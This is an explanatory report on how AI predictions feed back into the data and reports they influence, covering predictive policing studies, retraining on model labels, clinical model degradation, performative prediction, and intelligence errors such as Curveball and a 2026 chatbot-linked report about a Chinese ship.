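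The researchers arranged participants in eight successive groups of eight. Members of each group saw how the previous group had judged the same display, for example that seven of eight had chosen green. Seeing these judgements made people more accurate, but also more biased towards the colour that paid them.

To reduce the bias, the software used each earlier participant's other answers to estimate her bias. It then drew a new sample of the previous group's judgements, giving more weight to those that the group's shared bias had made less common. The next group might now see that six of eight had chosen green. The table shows how often people chose the colour that paid them, which an unbiased person would do 50% of the time.

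| Which earlier judgements people could see | Working alone | Seeing earlier judgements | Seeing resampled judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| More from the most biased people | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

Resampling removed 2.2 of the 2.7 points that seeing other people's judgements had added, and 3.6 of 4.9 points when the most biased people had the most influence. It did not significantly reduce accuracy in either experiment. In the loop arithmetic, resampling lowered the gain g but did not change the bias a that each new person brought.

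The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, but it depends on people having different biases. Half of the networks consisted of people paid for green dots and half of people paid for blue, so the overall population was roughly balanced and the software could adjust each network towards that balance. If everyone leaned the same way, as the first group did in the face experiment, a representative sample of their judgements would have the same bias.

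## What happens when a system learns from decisions it has influenced?

When an AI system's prediction influences a decision, that decision determines which outcomes people record, and engineers then train the next version on those records. The next version can learn the wrong patterns because the records leave out cases nobody examined, contain the system's own answers, or show outcomes that the decision changed.

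### Outcomes nobody records

Researchers speak of selective labels when a record contains outcomes only for the cases that an earlier decision caused someone to examine. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and a parole board learns who reoffends only among the prisoners it releases. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns and its software selects 100 of them for examination:

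| | Examined | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 100 | 900 |
| Returns that contain an error | 30 | 90 |
| Errors on record | 30 | 0 |

If engineers count the 900 unexamined returns as clean, the software seems to have found every error, when it found a quarter of them. The next version also trains on 90 faulty returns labelled as clean, so it learns to pass over others like them. Engineers can avoid these false labels by leaving out the unexamined returns, but then the next version learns nothing about the kinds of return the first version never selected. Collecting more records in the same way doesn't fix either problem.

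### Patrols that follow the record

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a single officer who covers two areas. Each day she chooses one at random, with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents. She records any crime she discovers there, and nobody records anything in the other area. She discovers crime at each area's true rate, so any distortion comes from the feedback loop, not from prejudice. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

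The model fails even if the two areas have identical crime rates. If each starts with one recorded incident, the first area's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A few chance discoveries early on bring more patrols to an area, those patrols discover more crime, and nothing in the model moves the shares back towards half.

If crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in another. The table shows a simplified version with 1,000 patrols per round, divided according to the incidents found in the previous round.

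| Round | Patrols in area A (10%) | Patrols in area B (11%) | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

The split in round 2 is exactly right, because area B has 11/21 (52.4%) of the crime. But area B's extra patrols then find extra incidents, which the software treats as evidence of even more crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every round.

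How fast this happens depends on how quickly old records drop out. The basic version of Ensign and colleagues' model keeps every record, so each new one matters less. If each area started with 100 records, and ignoring chance, area B would get 60% of the patrols only once the total reached about 14,400 records. The proof that B eventually gets all the patrols therefore doesn't show that patrol levels in two similar areas would diverge within a few years. They would diverge much sooner if the software trained only on recent records.

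### Correcting for where police went

The correction gives an incident less weight if police were likely to be there to find it. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but one gets 900 of 1,000 patrols and the other gets 100. If one patrol in ten finds an incident, officers find 90 incidents in the first area and 10 in the second. Ensign and colleagues would discard 90% of the first area's incidents and 10% of the second's, which leaves nine in each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

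The method filters the data that goes into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the program. But it needs some patrols in every area. By round 50 in the table, officers find about one incident per round in area A, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The method also assumes that officers find crime at the same rate per offence in both areas. If they search people more readily in one area, each patrol there finds more, and correcting for the number of patrols doesn't remove that difference. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once recorded crime stops tracking true crime.

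Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because in this model residents report them regardless of where the patrols go. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, the paper's formula gives area B 53.6% of the patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. That error is small compared with sending every patrol there, but it grows as the areas' crime rates diverge, which is when police have the most reason to treat the areas differently.

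Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on drug-crime data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another, chosen at random, had seven. Estimates based on a health survey were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 drug-use incidents per day, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. When the model learned only from discovered incidents, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area. With the correction, it settled at about the right share despite the unequal starting records.

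### The dispute over real police software

The Oakland data came from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). They applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing product, to police records of drug crime, and compared the areas it chose with where drug users probably lived. Lum's summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), reports that the algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, although drug use appeared to be much more widespread. Isaac's dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), adds that the software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

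Those results show the algorithm copying a bias already in the records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran another simulation in which officers had a 20% chance each day of discovering additional crime in the places the software targeted. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated in those places. Because the simulation assumed the extra discoveries, it shows how the algorithm would respond to them but not whether patrols make them. The study also didn't use any predictions that PredPol had given to police, as The Markup (2021) points out.

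Critics replied that PredPol didn't make predictions about drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys measure it independently of the police. Burglary has no equally convenient outside measure. The comparison also assumed that people use drugs at home. Lum accepts that they don't always, but about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which she thinks happens closer to home than dealing does.

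A harder objection is that most such software learns from crimes that victims report, such as burglary, rather than from arrests or drug searches. Sending more officers to a street doesn't directly create more burglary reports. HRDAG replies that willingness to report crime varies between neighbourhoods. This is a good reason to expect biased data, but there is a feedback loop only if patrols change how much people report.

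There is some evidence that reports rise with police numbers. Isaac cites a 1998 study by Levitt of 26 large American cities, in which 10% more police officers per head went with a 1.5% higher reporting rate for household thefts. If the same relation held between neighbourhoods and patrols followed reports in proportion, the loop gain would be about 0.15, which would enlarge an existing skew by less than a fifth in total. More police could also reduce reports, by deterring crime or losing people's trust. Isaac cites another study that estimated a net loss of 22,200 emergency calls from minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee after officers beat a man named Frank Jude.

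### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested the concern with arrests from a field trial. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the answer. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. An algorithm selected the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a crime analyst selected them on the others. The officers didn't know which method had been used. The patrols were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

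| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

When the algorithm chose the boxes, arrests in them roughly doubled, but so did reported crime, and arrests per crime stayed level or fell. Total arrests in each division did not rise significantly. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly either, in the boxes or across the divisions.

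Isaac criticises the analysis for counting arrests for every kind of offence, when the software predicted only three. He also points out that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. That matters here because the numbers are small. In Southwest's boxes, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days, a difference that could be real or due to chance.

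His own reanalysis divides arrests by each group's population and finds a significant increase for Black residents in the boxes. I don't find this convincing. The population is the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it leaves each group's percentage increase unchanged. The division also turns a handful of arrests into a rate per 100,000 people, and a test that treats such rates as counts can make a chance difference look significant. In Foothill, that increase was from two arrests to nine.

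Neither analysis of the daily comparison can detect a slow feedback loop. The researchers switched between the algorithm and the analysts from day to day within the same divisions, so crimes recorded on both kinds of day went into the same history. If the algorithm's patrols had gradually distorted that history, the distortion would have affected both kinds of day. To detect it, researchers would need to assign whole areas to one method for months or years and keep their data separate. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, rather than with fair policing. Brantingham and colleagues say that the trial can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that there may be reason for pessimism if software learns from arrests or from crimes that police have more discretion over.

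The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) later examined PredPol's real predictions across the United States. Neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off, and many went years without one. The neighbourhoods that the software targeted had more Black, Latino and low-income residents, and in some of them it predicted crimes every day. This is direct evidence of uneven targeting, but a feedback loop, biased starting data or real differences in crime could each have produced the same pattern.

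More recent work suggests that any feedback loop is less regular than the two-area model implies. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems using real crime data from Baltimore. In most scenarios, racial inequality in treatment grew over time unless the pattern of crime changed enough to send police to different neighbourhoods. The inequality could then subside for a while and intensify again. The researchers kept the simulations short because crime patterns also shift for other reasons, which makes it hard to attribute a long-term trend to feedback.

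### Training on the software's own labels

Software can also produce the labels for its own future training data. If people use a program to tag their photographs and then post them online, the company that made the program may later collect the tagged photographs to train a new version. Unlike the patrol model's loop, this one leaves no cases out, but some of the labels are copies of the program's answers.

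Taori and Hashimoto's *Data Feedback Loops* gives a limit on how far a bias can grow this way. In each round, the training data gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. Let δ (delta) be the most that a model's lean can exceed the lean of the data it learned from. Then, however many rounds follow:

total bias amplification ≤ δ(m + k)/m

This is the loop arithmetic from the start of the report in another form. Over many rounds, the model's labels make up k/(m + k) of the data, so that fraction of its bias returns. This fraction is the loop gain g. Training adds at most δ of new bias each round, so the bias settles at no more than δ/(1 − g). Since 1 − g is m/(m + k), the two formulas are the same. The bias can reach 5δ with 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, where g is 0.8, and 2δ with equal numbers of each.

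The bound covers only how far the model departs from the people's labels, not the people's own bias. It also holds only if δ applies to any labels the loop might produce and doesn't grow with the amount of data. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method that meets these conditions uniformly faithful. Suppose two-thirds of the hospital staff in a set of photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A program that always gives the likelier answer, as the AI in the face experiment tended to, calls everyone a nurse, so its δ is 33 percentage points. A program that randomly answers "nurse" two-thirds of the time makes more mistakes but keeps the original proportions.

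Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound on three tasks. In the first, a model classified images, half of which showed dogs. When the model labelled 80% of the new data, the share of images it called dogs rose by 0.8 points over the experiment, within the bound. Its overall accuracy also improved by 1.6 points because the training set grew tenfold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to stop.

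The second task was to label what people were doing in photographs and who they were. For activities in which 70% of the people in the data were women, the first model labelled 90% as women. With a δ of about 20 points and a gain of 0.8, the bound allowed an increase of 100 points, so it ruled out nothing. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as women, and 95% even when people labelled half of the new data. For activities in which most of the people were men, the bias towards men grew, so an average across all activities could have hidden much of the change.

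In the third task, a small language model completed sentences. When the model chose its words by searching for highly probable text, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This exceeded the estimated bound because the search method didn't meet the condition. When the model picked words at random according to their probabilities, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. But feedback reduced the toxicity of the search method's output from 14.5% to 11.5%, although the text the model learned from was 23% toxic. The model's output was already milder than its data, and the loop widened that difference.

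These experiments assume that people's own labels stay the same and that a constant share of new data comes from one model. Real users choose which outputs to post. If they mostly post the good ones, less of the error may return to the training data than the formula suggests, but if they post whatever fits their views, more of that bias could return.

### Clinical models and the patients they affect

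In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome that doctors later record. The intensive care example at the start of this report showed a wrong prediction making itself come true. Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die with full treatment. The software flags 80 of them and also flags 45 who would have lived. If clinicians withdraw treatment from everyone it flags, all 125 die:

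| | What the software achieved | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 with full treatment | 145 |
| Alarms that were correct | 80 of 125 (64%) | 125 of 125 (100%) |
| Deaths that it predicted | 80 of 100 (80%) | 125 of 145 (86%) |

The software looks better on both measures because of the people it harmed.

*MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, warns that retraining on such records can produce more false alarms later, and that developers should account for this when choosing the alarm threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer false alarms into the records but makes the software miss more patients who need attention. Adam and colleagues' simulations assume the worst case, that every false alarm comes true. This assumption suits decisions to withdraw treatment but fits badly where a wrong alarm leads to a harmless extra test that shows the patient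 is well.

Correct predictions can also make the next version of a model less accurate. Suppose software warns doctors about a set of test results that usually precedes death, and they respond in time to save the patient. The patient's record now pairs those results with survival. A new model trained on many such records underestimates how dangerous the results are, because the records don't show what would have happened without the warning.

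Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated this using data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results:

| What the hospital did | Effect |
|---|---|
| Used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once | Lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
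| Used a model that predicts kidney injury, then built a new one that predicts death | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Used both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of surviving patients that the software correctly leaves unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that the loss after retraining was measured with the model set to catch 90% of deaths. If the original model wrongly flagged 20 of every 100 survivors at that setting, losing 9% of its specificity would raise the number to about 27, and losing 39% would raise it to about 51. Staff would then face the false-alarm problem described earlier.

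The second row of the table is perhaps the most troubling for a hospital. The new model had never influenced a patient's care, but its training data reflected decisions that another model had influenced. Engineers who checked only their own software for feedback would have found none. These results come from simulations, so the size of the loss depends on assumptions about how often clinicians act on a warning and how well the treatment works. A hospital where staff ignore most warnings would contaminate its data less but also benefit less from the software.

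### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of these loops under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data produced by its own use would leave it unchanged.

Suppose a bank sets a group's interest rate according to its predicted default rate. If the prediction were zero, 8% of the group would default. Each percentage point added to the prediction raises the interest rate enough to cause another 0.2 percentage points of default. If the bank first predicts 8%, the actual default rate is 9.6%. After the bank retrains the model to predict 9.6%, the default rate rises to 9.92%. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 10%. At 10% the prediction is exactly right, but a fifth of the defaults result from the higher interest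 rates it led to.

Retraining settles here because only 0.2 of any change in the prediction returns as a change in the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version for models with many parameters. They write ε for how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β for how strongly a shift in the data can change the slope of the training error, and γ for how sharply that error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. Repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if:

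εβ/γ < 1

The left-hand side acts as the loop gain, since each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most that amount. The guarantee applies when the error has a single, well-defined minimum, which is not generally true of large neural networks, and when engineers retrain fully on enough new data each time. A system that fails the condition might still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

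When decisions depend on a sharp cut-off, retraining can easily make a model's predictions swing back and forth instead of settling. For example, a group of patients might have a 40% risk of death without a certain treatment and 10% with it, and doctors might treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. If a model predicts 40%, doctors treat the group and 10% die. Retrained on only that year's records, the model predicts 10%, so doctors stop treating the group and 40% die. The next retraining returns the prediction to 40% and the cycle repeats, with each prediction matching the previous year's death rate but missing the next year's by 30 percentage points.

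Even when retraining settles, the final model may predict poorly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can match the average outcomes it helps cause in each group and still have the largest prediction error of any model in the set it is compared with. Suppose a school gives each pupil just enough support to make their chance of passing equal to the predicted one. If the software predicts 50% for everyone, half pass, so the prediction is right on average but useless for telling who will pass. If it predicts 100%, everyone passes and every prediction is correct. Both models are stable, so retraining the first would not lead the school to the second.

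*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that researchers should stop treating such influence as a technical problem to be solved by finding an equilibrium, and that institutions should instead keep examining and adjusting the systems they use. The Baltimore simulations give some support to this view, since crime patterns there changed before any steady state was clear. The mathematics is still useful for finding out whether a loop is likely to run away, but stability is a poor goal in itself. In the two-area policing model, sending every patrol to area B is stable because officers then discover incidents only in area B.

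## How do errors gain credibility as they pass through reports and databases?

Once people repeat an AI system's error in reports and databases, the error can come back as evidence, even if the system is never retrained. The claim is no more accurate than before, but it looks much better supported.

### From a guess to a finding

Suppose an AI system reads an unclear shipping document and suggests what is in some crates. The suggestion might change like this as people pass it on:

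| Where the claim appears | Wording | What the reader can no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answer | "The crates may hold centrifuge parts, but the document is ambiguous." | How the system chose this reading |
| An analyst's notes | "The crates probably hold centrifuge parts." | That the document was ambiguous |
| A summary for a commander | "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts." | That the analyst had doubts |
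| A database entry | "Cargo: centrifuge parts" | Who made the judgement, and from what |

An error can gain credibility without anyone lying. A summary has to be shorter than the original, and qualifications are the easiest words to cut. A database may have a field for a shipment's cargo but none for doubts about it. By the last version, the claim's source is missing, so a reader who wanted to check it would not know where to start.

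Dropped caveats matter more when people build on the claim. Suppose the analyst has a 60% chance of being right that the crates hold centrifuge parts. A colleague treats this as certain and infers that the parts are for a weapons programme, which is 80% likely if the analyst is right. The colleague reports 80%, but the chance that both inferences are right is only 48%.

Published summaries of research can drift from the original findings in the same way. Defense One (2026), a news site that covers the US military, reports that Wharton researchers found people rely on a chatbot's judgement "even when they know it's wrong". That claim goes further than the experiments described earlier, which suggest that most people who followed wrong answers hadn't noticed the mistakes.

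The format of a document can add credibility too. Readers trust a standard intelligence report partly because writing one takes work, and people who do that work have usually checked their facts. Suppose that 90% of checked claims but only 10% of unchecked ones used to reach readers in this format. Readers who saw the format could then reasonably raise their odds that someone had checked the claim by a factor of nine. If software can put any claim into the format in seconds, 90% of unchecked claims may arrive that way as well, and the format is no longer evidence of checking. Readers who have relied on it for years may continue to trust it for a while.

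### Counting one report three times

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which a report should change a reader's belief:

odds after the report = odds before it × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, or odds of 1 to 99. A report that is ten times likelier if the claim is true raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. If a reader finds the same report in three places and treats each copy as independent, she multiplies by ten three times:

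| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| Two | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| Three | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

If 10 of 1,000 ships are carrying weapons parts, and an AI system flags half of those 10 and 5% of the other 990, it flags about 55 ships, of which 5 have the parts. If two colleagues then copy every flag into their own reports, each flagged ship has three reports against it, but still only 5 have the parts. A reader who thought the three reports were independent would expect about 50 of the 55 to have the parts.

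Three reports would justify 91% if their authors had worked separately. False flags would then rarely be on the same ship, and about ten of every eleven ships flagged in all three reports would have the parts.

Repetition can still add evidence if the person who repeats a claim checks it first. Suppose a colleague passes on 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones. She is then 1.5 times as likely to repeat a claim if it is true, so her repeating it raises the probability that it is true from 9% to 13%. If she passes on every report, her repetition adds no evidence.

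This is the same mistake the doctor made by counting one blood test twice, but it is harder to avoid. The doctor had seen the test and could have worked out that the software had used it too. Someone reading reports from three offices may have no way to tell that they are all based on the same answer from one system.

The loop closes when an AI system searches the database that holds the copies. It may retrieve its own earlier claim, now stored as an analyst's finding, and present it as support for the next answer. If readers accept that support at face value, the odds they give the claim rise tenfold with each round, although nobody has learned anything new about the ship.

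### Curveball

Intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake before they had chatbots. An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named "Curveball" sought asylum in Germany and falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence in a joint assessment that the country had such facilities.

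The Robb–Silberman report, published by a presidential commission in 2005, found that the agencies had based this judgement almost entirely on Curveball and that he had made up his claims. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated them without establishing whether he was reliable. The commission also criticised the daily intelligence briefings for senior officials, where constant repetition made very few sources look like many corroborating reports.

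A hundred reports from one man all depend on his honesty. If he is telling the truth, the hundredth may add useful detail, but he could invent it as easily as the first. The number of reports is therefore almost no help in deciding whether to believe him.

A few other sources appeared to support Curveball, but one of them was also a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a warning about him in May 2002 but failed to withdraw the report it had already distributed from him. Analysts used the report again within months, including in the October assessment. Once a claim has spread, correcting it everywhere requires knowing where all the copies are.

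### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a similar failure involving AI in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They write that an intelligence report circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

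Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the claim arose. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and wrongly identified the cargo.

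The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military officials began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead.

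All of this comes from people whom CNN did not name, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. The support for individual claims varies, as Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* and a Romanian account, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, make clear:

| Claim or question | Basis in CNN's reporting |
|---|---|
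| US forces moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two unnamed sources |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One unnamed source |
| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One unnamed source |
| What was the ship really carrying? | CNN could not determine this |
| Was the chatbot a commercial product or a government one? | CNN could not determine this |

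Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that CNN's account doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials eventually found the error. The chatbot may have invented a fact, as one source implied by calling the problem a hallucination. It may instead have misread a technical term or matched a genuine intercept to the wrong shipment. The difference matters for prevention because looking up each cited document would expose an invented one but not a real one about a different ship.

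The analyst's second use of AI added no evidence about the cargo, but it put the claim in a format that officials were used to trusting. If the analyst provided only a conclusion to write up, the software had no information about any doubts to include.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That description may fit the analyst, though we don't know what checks the analyst made. It fits the officials who received the report less well, because they seem to have learned only at the end that AI was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of chatbots would not have helped much unless someone had told them that this document came from one.

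The late check worked, but the selective-labels problem applies here too, so we can learn little from this case about how often such checks work. Boarding a Chinese ship is a drastic step, and officials would naturally look again before taking it. If a chatbot wrongly identified the cargo of a ship that nobody planned to board, the entry might stay in a database for years.

Readers can easily miscount the sources behind news coverage of the incident. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the articles from the other outlets above all repeat CNN's investigation, so they don't confirm it independently. They also differ on the number of sources, with Hindustan Times attributing the detail about armed personnel to two people and Ynet attributing it to all four. CNN's four sources are better evidence than four articles repeating the same report,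 but they too may have learned some of the facts from the same colleagues or documents.

### Asking for support

An error can also begin with a person's suspicion. In what we might call a confirming search, someone asks an AI system for evidence that a suspicion is right, and the system finds a great deal, all of which may be true.

Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has described a military example (CENTCOM, *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore*, 2023, for his role). Young Journalists Club, an Iranian state-run outlet, retells the example from an interview. Someone in the military becomes suspicious of a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup truck parked nearby may be connected with military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this, and within seconds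 it returns 15,000 items that seem to support him, though the house may still be the wrong target.

This hypothetical example, retold by an outlet hostile to the US military, isn't evidence that such a search has led to a strike, but its reasoning still holds.

The 15,000 items support the suspicion only if the same search would usually return fewer for an innocent house. Suppose the system searches a million messages, images and vehicle records from the area, and 1.5% of them could look suspicious to someone looking for a link to a given house. Any house on the street would then produce about 15,000 items. That result would be just as likely whether the suspicion was right or wrong, so it should not change the odds that the suspicion is right. If similar houses usually produced 2,000 items, a count of 15,000 might be worth investigating.

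Large numbers of weak items are especially misleading if a reader treats them as independent. Suppose she starts with a 1% suspicion and regards each item as only 1.01 times likelier if the suspicion is right. Even at that low weight, 1,000 items, a fifteenth of what the system found, would multiply the odds by about 21,000 and make her 99.5% sure. But many of the items may have the same origin, such as one informant's tip or one mistaken vehicle sighting, and the search has left out everything that points the other way.

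The number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths, described earlier, shows the same effect on a small scale. True examples chosen to fit people's guesses made them more confident but seldom led them to the rule. An intelligence analyst has more training and usually colleagues who can object, but those colleagues can't tell that the search was one-sided if they receive only the 15,000 items and not the request that produced them.

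### What AI changes

Curveball's story spread without AI, but AI might make such failures more common or harder to stop. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargaming at Stanford University, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing much less of its sources.

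Curveball's reports had a known origin, so an analyst could, in principle, have counted how many reports came from that one man. When a chatbot blends public web pages and secret intercepts into one paragraph, there may be no single source to count, and secrecy limits who can look up the intercepts. A reader may be unable to tell whether an alarming claim came from an intercept, a website or the chatbot's own guess.

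AI rewriting also hides copying. People who copy a report often keep its phrases, and an attentive reader may notice the same odd wording twice. AI can reword a claim each time, so three versions of one report can seem to come from three authors.

AI can also put more errors into circulation by increasing output, even if it makes each report more reliable. Suppose an office writes 50 reports a day and 2% of them contain a serious error. A reviewer reads them all and catches 60% of the errors, so of the one error a day, 0.4 get through. With AI, the office writes 150 reports a day and only 1% contain a serious error, but the reviewer still has time to read just 50. She now catches 0.3 of the 1.5 errors a day, so 1.2 reach other offices, three times as many as before, even though the error rate per report has halved.

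According to Știrile ProTV's version of CNN's report, some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said AI had pushed analysts to produce and share intelligence more quickly. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. These are insiders' impressions, and nobody has published a count of errors before and after the tools arrived. Faster reporting also leaves less time to correct mistakes. Over Iraq, the agencies had more than two years to discover that Curveball was unreliable and still failed. The officials who checked the report on the Chinese ship found the problem when aircraft were already in the air.

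Wider access to AI lets more people start the process. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* quotes a Pentagon memo on the aim of putting AI models in the hands of "our three million civilian and military personnel, at all classification levels". The same article says that parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying their output. An office that checks its own AI output carefully may still adopt unchecked claims from one that doesn't.

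### Finding the common source

Software could also help people catch these errors. A program can compare reports and look for shared phrases, identical figures, matching dates and shared mistakes. Shared mistakes are the most useful sign of a common origin, because two offices might independently learn that a ship has called at a certain port but are unlikely to misspell its name in the same way by chance. The program could then group reports that seem to have one origin and show them to the reader as a single source. Labels recording the source of each claim would make this much easier.

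Grouping can also cause the opposite error. If the program treats three independent reports as copies, a reader who should be 91% sure will be only 9% sure and may ignore a real threat. Showing the evidence that two reports may be related would therefore be safer than merging them without explanation.

AI can search for contrary evidence as quickly as it searches for support. An officer who suspects a house could ask the system to look for signs that it is an ordinary home. He could also run the original search on twenty similar houses nearby to see whether 15,000 items was unusual. Young Journalists Club reports that Moore wants people to be able to examine the chain of evidence and assess independent sources before making a final decision.

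A broader search can also find facts that never reached a targeting database. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that analysts missed public information about a school in Minab, Iran, or failed to add it to the database, and argues that even a simple internet search could have prevented the US strike on the school.

The system that made the original claim is a poor choice to check it, since it may misread the same document in the same way. Shi and colleagues found that different models' errors overlap, so a different model may be only a little better. The most useful check is often to go back to the original document or to get information that neither the analyst nor the software has used. For a ship, that might mean asking the port where it loaded or having someone who knows the trade read the manifest.

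Better software for tracing copies still won't establish whether the original claim is true. A program that grouped Curveball's reports would have shown analysts that almost 100 documents depended on one man, but they would still have had to find out whether he was telling the truth.

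## How have military operators responded to automated advice?

In combat, a crew may have less than a minute to check what a machine shows them. The best-documented failures include both contradicting what the machine showed and acting on its mistakes. In 1988, the crew of an American warship reported the opposite of what their consoles showed. In 2003, American missile crews fired on friendly aircraft that their system had misclassified as enemy missiles. Researchers have since run experiments on a similar identification task, though mostly with civilians.

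### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, displays and missile control. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's data tapes with what the crew had told their captain.

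| | What the ship's data showed | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Route | Inside its assigned air corridor | Veering into an attack |
| Type of aircraft | No identification, only transponder codes | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

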